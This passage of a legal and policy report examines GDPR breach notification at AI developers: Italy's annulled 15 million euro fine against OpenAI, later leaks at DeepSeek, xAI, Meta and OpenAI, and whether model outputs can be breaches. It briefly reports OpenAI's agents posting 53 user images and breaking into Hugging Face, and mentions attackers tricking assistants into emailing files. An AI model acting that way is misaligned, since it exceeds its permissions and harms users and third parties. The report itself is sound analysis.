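But OpenAI was also under public pressure to explain itself. Altman had promised a "technical postmortem" on Twitter while news coverage was still about chat titles, and journalists were waiting for it. Some customers had also received emails containing part of a stranger's card details, and any of them could have posted a screenshot. OpenAI might well have published the same account without the GDPR, though perhaps later or with less about the payments.

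The regulators obtained facts that OpenAI left out of its post. The company did not tell the public when the first user had complained, how many people the leak affected in any country, that it considered the risk low, or about the notification to Ireland. The time of the complaint matters most for judging whether OpenAI met its deadline, because without it an outsider can't tell when the 72 hours might have started.

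These facts reached the public because Italian and Korean officials investigated and announced what they had found. In Korea that took four months, and the decision by Italy's Garante came more than a year and a half after the leak. The Korean inquiry also gave the public an outside judgement on whether OpenAI's security had been adequate, which OpenAI could not provide itself.

Other developers learned about the flaw much sooner, from public information. On 26 March an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the affected versions of the redis-py library. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the entry in *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), with a note that it was a response to reports about ChatGPT. By the time the entry appeared, OpenAI had already explained the bug step by step in its post and sent a patch to the library's maintainers, neither of which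 Article 33 required.

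## Why did Italy fine OpenAI, and why did a court annul the fine?

On 2 November 2024 Italy's Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros over how it had launched and run ChatGPT. Only 320,000 euros of that concerned the March 2023 breach, and the Garante imposed it because OpenAI had reported the leak to Ireland's authority but not to Italy's. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole fine. The judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

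### What the Garante punished

The Garante charged OpenAI in January 2024, gave the company a hearing that April and announced its ruling, decision No. 755, on 20 December. Press reports of the leak had prompted the inquiry, but most of the violations that the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found would have existed without it:

- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the breach.
- It could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.
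- Its privacy policy, which was available only in English, did not tell people that it used their data for training.
- It had no way of checking users' ages, although its terms required under-18s to have a parent's permission.
- It mishandled an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The campaign was one of nine conditions the Garante set for ChatGPT's return to Italy in 2023. OpenAI was supposed to tell Italians through radio, television, newspapers and the internet that it had probably collected their data and that they could ask for its deletion. It had to agree the contents with the Garante first. Instead, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and bought space in two newspapers, without the Garante's approval. OpenAI later called this a misunderstanding. In addition to the fine, the Garante ordered it to run a new six-month campaign.

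The Garante dropped a charge about children's consent. It also declined to rule on whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR, because it regarded that violation as ongoing and OpenAI now had a lead authority in Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante brought its charges. The Garante sent the question of false statements to Ireland but kept the rest of the case, a choice that later led a court to annul the whole decision.

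### Why telling Ireland was not enough

OpenAI argued that it had relied in good faith on Ireland's data-protection authority to pass the report on, because it expected the Irish subsidiary it was setting up to become its only establishment in the EU.

The Garante answered that the one-stop-shop doesn't cover a planned subsidiary, and by OpenAI's own account the Irish company did not yet exist on the day of the leak. OpenAI created it on 24 March 2023, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome. That was one day after the notification deadline. Even an earlier registration might not have helped, because the Garante cited the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) for the principle that an establishment has to be a real and lasting operation, not just paperwork. Without such an establishment, OpenAI had to notify the authority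 of every country with affected users, and it had counted 440 affected users in Italy.

The Garante has the better legal argument, though OpenAI plausibly acted in good faith. OpenAI told another EU regulator how many Italians were affected, which a company trying to hide the leak from Italy would be unlikely to do. The EDPB also did not finalise its advice to notify every authority until five days after OpenAI wrote to Ireland. But the older advice would have helped OpenAI only if it had a representative in Ireland, and the published part of its defence relies on the planned subsidiary without mentioning a representative. The Garante blacked out five points of that defence, so OpenAI may have made better arguments that are not public.

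OpenAI also said that the risk to users was low. That counts against a duty to warn users, but less strongly against a duty to notify an authority, because a low risk is not the same as an unlikely one. Still, the Garante gave no risk assessment of its own in its published findings on the breach. It noted OpenAI's low rating and then discussed which authority OpenAI should have told.

Some press accounts leave out the notification to Ireland. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, lists "an unreported data breach" among the Garante's findings. The Garante accepted that OpenAI had reported the breach within 72 hours, but objected to where OpenAI had sent the report.

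### Did OpenAI's emails admit a high risk?

In its charges, the Garante argued that OpenAI's emails to users amounted to an admission of high risk, because the law requires such emails only when the risk is high.

The inference doesn't hold, because Article 34 requires a company to warn people in some cases but doesn't prevent it from warning them in others. The public pressure on OpenAI is enough to explain the emails. The company had an obvious interest in calling the risk low, but its emails are consistent with that assessment.

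The Garante didn't need the argument either, because it accused OpenAI of violating Article 33, which applies at a much lower level of risk. If the risk had been high, Article 34 would have required OpenAI to write to its users, which OpenAI had already done.

By the time of its final decision, the Garante had stopped relying on this point, and its findings describe OpenAI's emails as voluntary. Dropping the point was sensible if the aim is to bring incidents to light. If regulators treated a warning as an admission, lawyers would advise companies not to send one unless the law clearly required it, and fewer people would learn that their data had leaked.

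### How the 15 million euros breaks down

| Violation | Fine (euros) | Share of total | Seriousness, according to the Garante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | 9,000,000 | 60% | High |
| Information campaign | 5,680,000 | 38% | High |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the breach | 320,000 | 2% | Low |

The Garante set a single amount for the violations involving legal basis, transparency and age checks because it regarded them as parts of the same conduct. It treated the other two violations separately. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the total within sixty days, but it went to court.

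The fine for the missing notification was far below the legal maximum. OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about 948 million euros, so the 2% ceiling in Article 83(4) allowed the Garante to fine it up to about 19 million euros for this violation. The Garante imposed less than a fiftieth of that, roughly three hours of the company's revenue. The fine for OpenAI's mistakes with the information campaign was almost eighteen times as large.

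The amount looks less trivial per person affected. It comes to about 727 euros for each of the 440 Italian users, while South Korea's fine for failing to report the same leak came to about four dollars per user.

The Garante gave several reasons for rating this violation low. The leak had affected few Italians, resulted from a bug in open-source software and exposed ordinary personal data. OpenAI had quickly taken ChatGPT offline, fixed its own systems and helped repair the shared software. It had also notified an authority, though the wrong one.

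Most of these reasons are sound, but two understate the leak. The figure of 440 probably leaves out Italians on the free version. A billing address is ordinary data, but the title of a chatbot conversation can reveal an illness or a divorce.

The rating for notifying the wrong authority matters more to whether the law brings incidents to light. It suggests that the Garante would have treated silence more harshly, so a developer that reads the decision has reason to report promptly even if it is unsure which authority to notify.

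The Garante's reasoning on fault is less complete. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation. OpenAI argued that the Garante had shown neither intent nor negligence, because OpenAI was a research organisation and had not expected ChatGPT to become a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with the GDPR before it starts processing people's data, whether or not its product succeeds, and that a lack of staff is no excuse. This answers OpenAI's point about the launch, but the Garante did not separately explain why sending a timely notification to Ireland was negligent.

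The decision also appears to contain a slip. Its operative part, the final passage that orders OpenAI to pay, lists Article 32, on the security of processing, among the articles the company violated, and omits Article 33. Yet the Garante never charged OpenAI under Article 32, and its reasoning finds a violation of Article 33. The list also omits the provision on disobeying the Garante's orders, which accounted for 5.68 million euros of the fine. Someone who read only the last pages would conclude that Italy had punished OpenAI for poor security. The judge in Rome correctly described the charge as a failure to notify and did not comment on the discrepancy.

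### Why the judge annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full 15 million euros. On 18 March 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision. The court's reasoning became public on 28 May.

The court annulled the fine solely on the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the legal power, or *competence*, to decide the case. Under the one-stop-shop, Ireland's regulator became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, while the Italian case was pending, and the Garante issued its decision more than eight months later.

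The GDPR has no rule for when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the judge turned to the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. According to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on the Competence of a Supervisory Authority*, the French and Swedish authorities had asked for the opinion to find out when an authority's competence becomes fixed. One possibility was when the authority receives a complaint or first looks into the matter.

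The EDPB chose a much later moment, the final decision, so competence can pass to another authority until then. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, when a company from outside the EU sets up its main establishment in an EU country, every pending case moves to that country's authority. That authority then continues the case with the other authorities concerned.

By this reasoning, the Garante had acted lawfully when it opened the case in January 2024 but should have transferred it to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February. Authorities in other countries had done so, which the judge counted as further support for OpenAI's reading of the rules.

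The Tribunale di Roma also considered the exceptions that let an authority that isn't the lead handle a case that concerns only its own country, take urgent provisional measures, or step in if the lead authority declines a case. None of these applied in November 2024. The exception for urgent measures does allow a quick intervention like the Garante's emergency order of March 2023.

### Violations that were already over

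The Garante had expected this objection. It accepted that Ireland's regulator was now the lead authority for OpenAI, and had sent it the ongoing violations. But it argued that violations OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024 stayed with the authority that had jurisdiction when they happened.

The Garante considered the missing notification a clear example of a completed violation, because OpenAI's 72 hours to notify ran out on 23 March 2023. It found support in paragraph 16 of Opinion 8/2019, where the EDPB says that the questions it is answering mainly concern continuing violations.

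The judge rejected this distinction for several reasons. The first was that the EDPB would not have used the word "mainly" if it had wanted to limit its opinion to continuing violations. In the judge's reading, the paragraph only observes that a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long violation.

Another reason was legal certainty. The EDPB had picked the final decision as the cut-off because everyone can tell when it happens, which reduces the risk that two authorities both claim a case or that neither does. It is often harder to tell whether a violation has ended. If competence depended on that, a court would have to study the substance of each violation to decide whether the right authority had brought the case, although competence is supposed to be settled first. One inquiry could also be split between two countries, as the Italian one was.

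The Garante's own decision shows how difficult the classification can be. It treated the lack of age checks as a violation that OpenAI completed on 30 November 2022, the day it released ChatGPT. But OpenAI went on accepting users without age checks for another four months, and when the Garante assessed the violation's seriousness, it gave the duration as 30 November 2022 to 30 March 2023. Even the missing notification is open to argument. The GDPR lets companies notify late if they explain the delay, so OpenAI's duty to notify the Garante arguably did not end with the deadline.

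The Garante also invoked the principle that a new rule doesn't apply to past events. The judge replied that the rules had not changed between 2023 and 2024, but the facts had, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland.

### What the court left undecided

The judge accepted the first ground and so did not examine the other nine. In the fourth, which concerned the breach, OpenAI argued that the Garante had misapplied Article 33 together with Article 56, which covers lead authorities. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI should have notified Italy, or on whether a company about to open an office in Ireland may treat the Irish authority as its lead.

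The judgment gives at most a hint about which authorities must be notified of a breach. The judge said that the Garante had legitimately opened its case before 15 February 2024, which fits the Garante's view that OpenAI had no lead authority when the leak happened. But that remark is only about who may bring a case.

OpenAI won the case, as reported in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that lists the case among its client successes. But the court did not find that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the judge left several issues open, including the legal basis for training, the privacy policy, the age checks and the breach. She made each side pay its own costs, citing the novelty of the questions and the narrow ground of her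 decision.

### Can anyone still punish the missing notification?

In June 2026 Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data-protection lawyer, published *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment. They mainly object that the judge explained how Italy lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained it. Ireland's regulator is the lead authority because OpenAI has an establishment there. OpenAI had none there in March 2023, so Ireland may have no power over what the company did then. If so, no authority can now punish the company for that conduct.

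The breach charge shows the problem most clearly. OpenAI's deadline for notifying the Garante passed the day before its Irish subsidiary was created. If Ireland took over this charge, its data-protection authority, which received OpenAI's notification, would have to judge whether OpenAI was wrong to notify it alone.

Christakis and Monga worry that other companies will copy the sequence. Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, which has no EU establishment and which a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. If DeepSeek opened a European subsidiary and obtained recognition for it a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, then under the Court of Rome's reasoning, that authority and all the others would lose their cases. It is uncertain whether the country DeepSeek chose could punish violations that ended before the company arrived.

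They also complain that the judge erased the distinction between finished and continuing violations without examining it. That is too harsh, since she spent several paragraphs explaining why the distinction should not decide competence. A fairer criticism is that she relied on the EDPB's wording and on legal certainty without asking what would happen to violations that ended before there was any lead authority.

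The Garante's distinction has some support elsewhere. In April 2023, the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate the national inquiries into ChatGPT. The taskforce said in a footnote to its May 2024 report that pending cases about "continuing or continuous" violations should go to the lead authority, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The taskforce would have had little reason to single out those cases if every pending case had to move.

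There is still a good argument for the judgment. Opinion 8/2019 says that *any* pending case will continue under the new lead authority. Most cases concern past conduct, so this would make little sense if the new authority had no power over what happened before the company arrived. The enforcement gap that Christakis and Monga describe is therefore only a possibility until the Irish authority or a court addresses the question.

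The judgment also avoids conflicting decisions. If every authority could keep jurisdiction over violations it considered finished, OpenAI might have faced separate decisions about the same launch in up to thirty countries, with different findings and a fine in each. Under the one-stop-shop, the Garante would still have been an authority concerned in the case, with a right to take part in the Irish decision.

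The manoeuvre is also harder than it may sound. The EDPB requires an establishment to be genuine, and almost eleven months passed between the creation of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and its recognition. A quick regulator can finish before then. South Korea's regulator issued its fine four months after the leak, whereas the Garante took ten months just to bring charges.

The judge's reading of Opinion 8/2019 is the more natural one. But the opinion is guidance, as she acknowledged, and it may not have been written with a company in mind that served the whole EU from abroad for more than a year before choosing a regulator. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should decide whether a lead authority's power extends to conduct that predates the establishment. That would settle the question for all EU countries, which a single judge in Rome cannot do.

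### What has happened since

The Cross-Border Data Forum reported at the time that the Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 but could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the reasoning. On 4 June, a week after the reasoning came out, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. Neither source reports an appeal.

The court suspended the decision in 2025, and the Garante then removed it from its website before the judgment. Copies remain elsewhere. The decision matters for the public record because it contains facts about the leak that OpenAI left out of its own account.

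The Irish authority holds at least two sets of files on ChatGPT's early days, one from the Garante on the violations it considered ongoing and one from the authorities that gave up their own cases. It is much less clear what Ireland has done with them. By March 2026 no European authority apart from the Garante had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum. According to the same article, a representative of one national authority announced soon after the Italian fine that a decision on OpenAI was ready and about to be published, but it never appeared. Ireland may still be investigating, since authorities can work on a case for years before they publish anything.

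Critics doubt that Ireland will be tough. The privacy campaign group noyb says that large firms have paid only 0.6% of the fines the Irish authority has nominally imposed on them. That figure reflects long court appeals as well as the authority's own conduct. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the authority in a dispute over whether the authority had to investigate a complaint about Meta dating from 25 May 2018, the first day the GDPR applied.

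Ireland has acted faster in other AI cases, though without imposing fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. That August it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using its European users' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop for good, and the case ended within weeks. Both interventions dealt with what companies planned to do or were still doing, so they offer little guide to how Ireland would treat OpenAI's failure to notify another country in 2023.

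### Which authority leads for other AI developers

Ireland's data-protection authority is now the most important privacy regulator for the AI industry in Europe. It is the lead authority for OpenAI, and PPC Land reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple also have their European headquarters in Ireland. It was also the lead authority in the case against X. A developer with its headquarters in another EU country answers to that country's authority, so France's would oversee Mistral, which is based in Paris.

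If the ChatGPT leak happened today, OpenAI would therefore be right to notify only the Irish authority, and the Garante would depend on Ireland for the information. In 2023, OpenAI mistakenly acted as though this arrangement already applied. The change would make little practical difference to the 440 Italians, since OpenAI wrote to them directly. It would matter more to the Garante, which would have to work through another authority on a leak that affected people in Italy.

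Developers without an EU establishment have no lead authority, so each national regulator can investigate and fine them on its own. The annulment did not change this, and the Garante has continued to use the power. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, 158,000 euros, according to *AI*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The company had been late to appoint an EU representative, which only companies without an EU establishment must have. Its other violations included an inadequate privacy notice and weak protection for children.

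DeepSeek is in the same position, and the Garante has banned its chatbot in Italy. After a leak that affected users across Europe, DeepSeek would have to send up to thirty notifications, compared with one for Google. This wider duty gives more regulators a chance to learn of an incident directly. It also falls on the companies that European regulators find hardest to inspect, because they have no office in the EU.

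## Which other leaks at AI developers came to light, and did the law cause it?

At least six more leaks of user data at AI developers became public between January 2025 and September 2026. A security company found one, and journalists reported two. A fourth was visible to anyone who scrolled through the developer's app. OpenAI announced the other two, and it is unclear whether breach notification law influenced its decision.

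A company could provide good evidence that the law was responsible by saying that it had notified an authority and told the public as a result. A regulator's published decision could also provide such evidence. Ireland's Data Protection Commission published one in 2025 about a breach at a Dublin education board, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If a journalist published the news before the company notified an authority, the notification can't explain how the news came out. If a company hasn't announced a notification, we can't tell whether it made one, because a company that notifies an authority doesn't have to announce it.

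### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's chatbot became famous, the cloud-security company Wiz tested how well DeepSeek protected its systems. Wiz's researchers listed about thirty of DeepSeek's web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for less common ways into the same servers and, within a few minutes, found a database that needed no password.

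Anyone who found the database could search it from an ordinary browser. One table held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' conversations in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz then published its findings, which Fortune (2025) covered on 31 January.

Nobody has said how many people the leak affected. The number can't be worked out from the million log entries alone, because one person's conversation can produce many entries. It is also not known whether anyone found the database before Wiz did.

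DeepSeek could have argued that the risk to users was low because Wiz was a trustworthy recipient, but it would have needed records showing that nobody else had accessed the open database. Without them, it probably had to notify every authority concerned. Wiz's account doesn't mention DeepSeek notifying any authority. The European investigations of DeepSeek and the Italian ban on its chatbot don't show that a regulator acted because of the open database.

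DeepSeek seems not to have known that its database was open until Wiz's researchers contacted it, so the 72-hour deadline for notification had not started to run, and the law alone would not have brought this leak to light that month. The researchers' message probably created the duty to notify.

### Conversations that users published by accident

In the summer of 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had made them searchable by choosing each conversation and then ticking a box, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025). Many seem not to have understood what the box did. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, described "a material volume of users" who had inadvertently made private chats public.

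The magazine Fast Company broke the story. OpenAI first replied that its labelling was "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). It then removed the feature, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, conceded that the feature had made accidental sharing too easy. The conversations didn't directly identify the users, but several contained details that would help a stranger work out who they were.

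Three weeks later Forbes reported a much larger case at xAI. Search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with its chatbot Grok, compared with just over 4,500 from ChatGPT, according to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). The Grok conversations included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. When a user pressed "share", perhaps to send a conversation to a friend, Grok created a web page for it that search engines could list. Unlike ChatGPT, Grok didn't warn users about this. Two users contacted by Forbes had not known that their conversations were public.

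xAI had reason to know about the problem. Google had taken conversations with its own chatbot, Bard, out of search results in 2023, and Musk had used ChatGPT's embarrassment to promote Grok. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Meta's AI app also had a share button, which posted conversations to a public feed called Discover. Many users didn't realise this, and some of what they posted was highly personal. Nolan doesn't say how many Meta users or conversations were involved, or who noticed first.

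### Is an accidental publication a breach of security?

A shared conversation counts as a personal-data breach only if someone disclosed it without authorisation and a breach of security caused the disclosure.

The ChatGPT conversations may fail the first test, because the users ticked a box that allowed search engines to list them. But users could not agree to publish the secrets of other people they asked about, such as a colleague or ex-husband. If the box's label was confusing, OpenAI may have broken the GDPR's separate rules on telling people clearly what happens to their data.

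The Grok conversations pass the first test more easily, because a user who shares a conversation with a friend has not authorised xAI to make it available to everyone who uses Google.

It is harder to say whether this was a breach of security. On a narrow reading, it wasn't, because nobody broke in, no safeguard failed, and Grok's share button did what xAI had built it to do. The obvious rule for such a case is Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default, which requires companies to ensure that personal data don't become accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" unless the person concerned intervenes. A company that violates Article 25 can be fined, but it doesn't have to report the violation within 72 hours.

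On a broader reading, security means keeping data away from people who shouldn't see them, whatever the cause of a failure. The EDPB's guidance, which covers accidents and failures in a company's own processing, supports this reading. Websites also routinely tell search engines to ignore certain pages, so one could describe xAI's failure to do so as a missing safeguard.

The broader reading seems better for Grok, where users had no warning. ChatGPT's searchable conversations were probably not a breach, at least of the users' own data. Whether Meta's case was a breach depends on what Meta told people who used its share button. No regulator appears to have ruled on any of the three.

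Under the narrow reading, xAI might not have to tell anyone if its own design put 370,000 Grok conversations on Google, although the users would be no better off than if a bug had done it, in which case xAI would almost certainly have had to notify an authority.

### How the Mixpanel breach passed from supplier to developer

OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to track activity on its website for developers who build products on OpenAI's models. Mixpanel collected the data on OpenAI's behalf, which would normally make Mixpanel a processor and OpenAI the controller. In November 2025 an attacker stole some of that data from Mixpanel.

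The attacker got in by sending Mixpanel's staff fraudulent text messages. Mixpanel detected the campaign on 8 November, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. It learned on 9 November that the attacker had exported customer data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The stolen file contained users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, and browser and account information, but no conversations, passwords or payment details. OpenAI has not said how many people's data it contained.

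Under the GDPR, news of such a breach should travel in up to three steps.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mixpanel told OpenAI about the incident soon after discovering it but did not share the stolen data until 25 November, sixteen days after learning of the theft.

OpenAI's 72-hour deadline for notifying an authority depended on what Mixpanel first told it. If Mixpanel said that OpenAI's users were affected, the deadline fell in mid-November, before OpenAI had a list of names. If Mixpanel said only that it was investigating something, OpenAI may have had until 28 November. Neither company has published that first message.

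If people in the EU were affected, OpenAI probably had to notify a data-protection authority. It could hardly have claimed that a risk to users was unlikely, because its own notice warned them that criminals might use the data for phishing. The notification would have gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which also handled a complaint about OpenAI lodged with the Dutch authority, according to the commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). It is not known whether OpenAI notified the commission. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention a regulator, and Mixpanel's mentions only law enforcement.

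OpenAI published its notice on 26 November and began emailing affected users, which it presented as a matter of transparency. The law may not have required the emails, since a leaked name and email address don't usually put someone at high risk.

The theft of OpenAI user data from its supplier Mixpanel is one of the two leaks, out of six, where the law could have made a difference. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI did not disclose the theft in response to a press report. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel announced the breach a day after OpenAI did. OpenAI learned of the breach from Mixpanel, as the GDPR requires.

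But other explanations are just as plausible. Companies often contractually require suppliers to report breaches, so Mixpanel might have told OpenAI anyway. The attack also affected several other Mixpanel customers, any of which could have made it public. OpenAI had an incentive to disclose it first and explain that the attacker had not entered OpenAI's own systems.

The notice was also incomplete for more than three weeks. It originally said that the breach affected users of the developer service. On 19 December OpenAI added that it had also affected some ChatGPT users, who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says it had emailed those people at the same time as the others, before it updated the public notice.

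### OpenAI's announcement about 53 images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), the agents had been using the images in research and training, and the links to them were not publicly listed. OpenAI has had most of the images taken down.

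The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that the figure of 53 could refer to images or to users who had each uploaded several. The article also calls this the first known security incident at OpenAI to affect user data, which overlooks the Mixpanel theft and the March 2023 breach. It says the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but ChatGPT allows this by default, so some may never have made a choice.

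OpenAI declined to say when its agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people, Reuters reported (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Without a date, nobody outside the company can tell how long OpenAI took to disclose the leak.

OpenAI had several reasons to make the announcement. Since July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it had been searching its logs for other misbehaviour. Outside researchers were also finding and publishing cases. On 16 September OpenAI had promised to disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". It says it has notified dozens of organisations whose websites or services its agents may have harmed, but it is not known whether it told a data-protection authority about the images.

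The law could have led to the same announcement. OpenAI strips account details from images before using them for training, and says it can't trace these images to the people who uploaded them. It therefore couldn't email those people, and in such cases Article 34 requires a public announcement if the risk is high. An outsider can't tell from the announcement alone whether OpenAI's lawyers had concluded that this rule applied or whether the company was just keeping its promise.

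### Routes of discovery compared

| Leak | Scale | How the public found out | Authority notified? | Evidence that the law prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Over 1 million log entries; number of people not known | Wiz found it, told DeepSeek and published | Not known | None; Wiz made it public |
| Searchable ChatGPT conversations, summer 2025 | Over 4,500 conversations; number of people not known | Fast Company reported it; OpenAI responded within days | Not known; probably not required | None; the press was first |
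| Searchable Grok conversations, August 2025 | Over 370,000 conversations; number of people not known | Forbes reported it | Not known | None; the press was first |
| Meta AI's Discover feed, 2025 | Not known | The conversations appeared on a public feed; first finder not known | Not known | None; the conversations were already public |
| Mixpanel theft, November 2025 | Not known | OpenAI announced it 17 days after Mixpanel learned of the theft | Not known | Unclear; the GDPR requires a supplier to tell its client, but other motives would also explain the announcement |
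| Images posted by OpenAI's agents, announced September 2026 | 53 images or users | OpenAI announced it; delay not known | Not known | Unclear; OpenAI was already disclosing other incidents involving its agents |

There is little sign that regulators acted on these leaks. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises most of the companies in the table, announced three new inquiries in 2025, into a children's hospital, TikTok's transfers of data to China, and X's use of Europeans' data to train AI. The X inquiry began in the spring, months before Forbes wrote about the Grok conversations. The commission may have dealt with some of the leaks informally, as it often does with large technology companies. But the chapter on breaches in its annual report names no AI developer, and the entry on ChatGPT Agent describes a review before launch. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence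 Innovation* (2026), a review of five years of supervising AI, has sections on transparency, children and automated decisions, but none on breaches.

### How much six leaks can show

The law can't be shown to have brought any of the six cases to light. It was not the reason the public found out about the first four, but it may have helped bring the last two to light.

The four leaks that outsiders brought to light, or could see for themselves, were easy to find. Anyone with a browser could have opened DeepSeek's database or searched Google for Grok conversations. A journalist would have had much more trouble discovering that a thief had copied a file from Mixpanel, or that an agent had posted pictures at unlisted addresses. If the law does bring leaks to light, it would probably matter most in cases like these, which hardly anyone outside the company could notice. Outsiders also have the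 least evidence in these cases about why the company disclosed the leak.

The sample is also skewed because it contains only leaks that became news. If a developer notified an authority of a leak and fixed it without press coverage, the leak would not appear in the table, even though the law had worked as intended. Ireland's authority received 5,692 breach notifications under the GDPR in 2025, and the press covered few of them. Half of all the breaches reported to it involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person. Public bodies and banks sent the most reports, but the authority doesn't say how many came from AI developers. The six cases are therefore very weak evidence of what regulators know.

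These six leaks are weak evidence even about the leaks that become public. Three of them involve nearly the same mistake with a share button, so there are only about four independent cases. If the law prompted a third of all the leaks that become public, a random sample of four would still include none of those about one time in five. OpenAI accounts for three of the six, which may reflect how closely journalists watch the company more than how often it leaks data.

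## Can a model's output or an agent's action be a personal-data breach?

A personal-data breach almost certainly occurs when an attacker tricks an AI assistant into emailing a user's files to a stranger, but almost certainly not when a chatbot falsely states that a real person has a criminal record, even though the false statement may do the person more harm.

The legal definition of a personal-data breach covers harm to personal data only when a breach of security causes it. This requirement is the hardest part of the definition to apply to AI, because a model can reveal or invent information about people while working as its developer designed it to.

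### False statements about real people

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a teacher in Turin went to prison for fraud. The statement is still personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which explains how the GDPR applies to AI models, says that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate.

The case against a duty to notify is much stronger than the case for one. The best argument for calling this a breach is that the chatbot altered the teacher's data. It may have learned from correct articles about the teacher and produced a wrong version, much as a faulty program might overwrite a correct entry in a database. But the articles are unchanged, and HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority, stresses that a model composes its answers afresh rather than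 looking them up like database entries. The chatbot also didn't disclose a conviction, since there was none, and no safeguard against intruders or leaks failed.

Regulators treat such statements as a matter of accuracy, because the GDPR separately requires personal data to be correct. The HmbBfDI discusses a person who types their own name into a chatbot and gets false information back. That person can ask the organisation running the chatbot what data it holds on them, and have the data corrected or, in some cases, erased. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch also applies the accuracy principle to invented statements.

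The accuracy rule is also more useful to someone who wants to complain. It gives the teacher a claim against the company. Breach notification would produce a report to an authority and perhaps an email telling the teacher what they already know. Italy's Garante objected to ChatGPT's false statements in 2023 without calling them a breach, and later left the question to Ireland. No authority or court appears to have treated an invented statement as a notifiable breach.

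The answer would change if someone had tampered with the data. If an intruder edits the customer records that a bank's chatbot uses, and the chatbot then gives staff a false report that a reliable customer has defaulted, the bank has suffered a breach of integrity.

### Does a model contain the data it learned from?

Chatbots sometimes reveal true information about a person. Models can reproduce parts of their training texts almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Pesch lists studies that extracted training data from GPT-2 in 2021 and 2022, from Llama-65B and other models in 2023, and from GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 in 2025. The researchers recovered software code, copyrighted texts and people's contact details.

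It is hard to tell a memorised fact from an invented one without the full training data, so a user who sees a stranger's phone number in an answer may not know whether the chatbot leaked it or made it up. The developer is much better placed to check.

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model that can do this contains personal data. The HmbBfDI argued in July 2024 that it doesn't. A language model splits text into fragments called tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context and stores that relationship as numbers. In the HmbBfDI's view, those numbers represent patterns in language and contain no information about a particular Mia Müller. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

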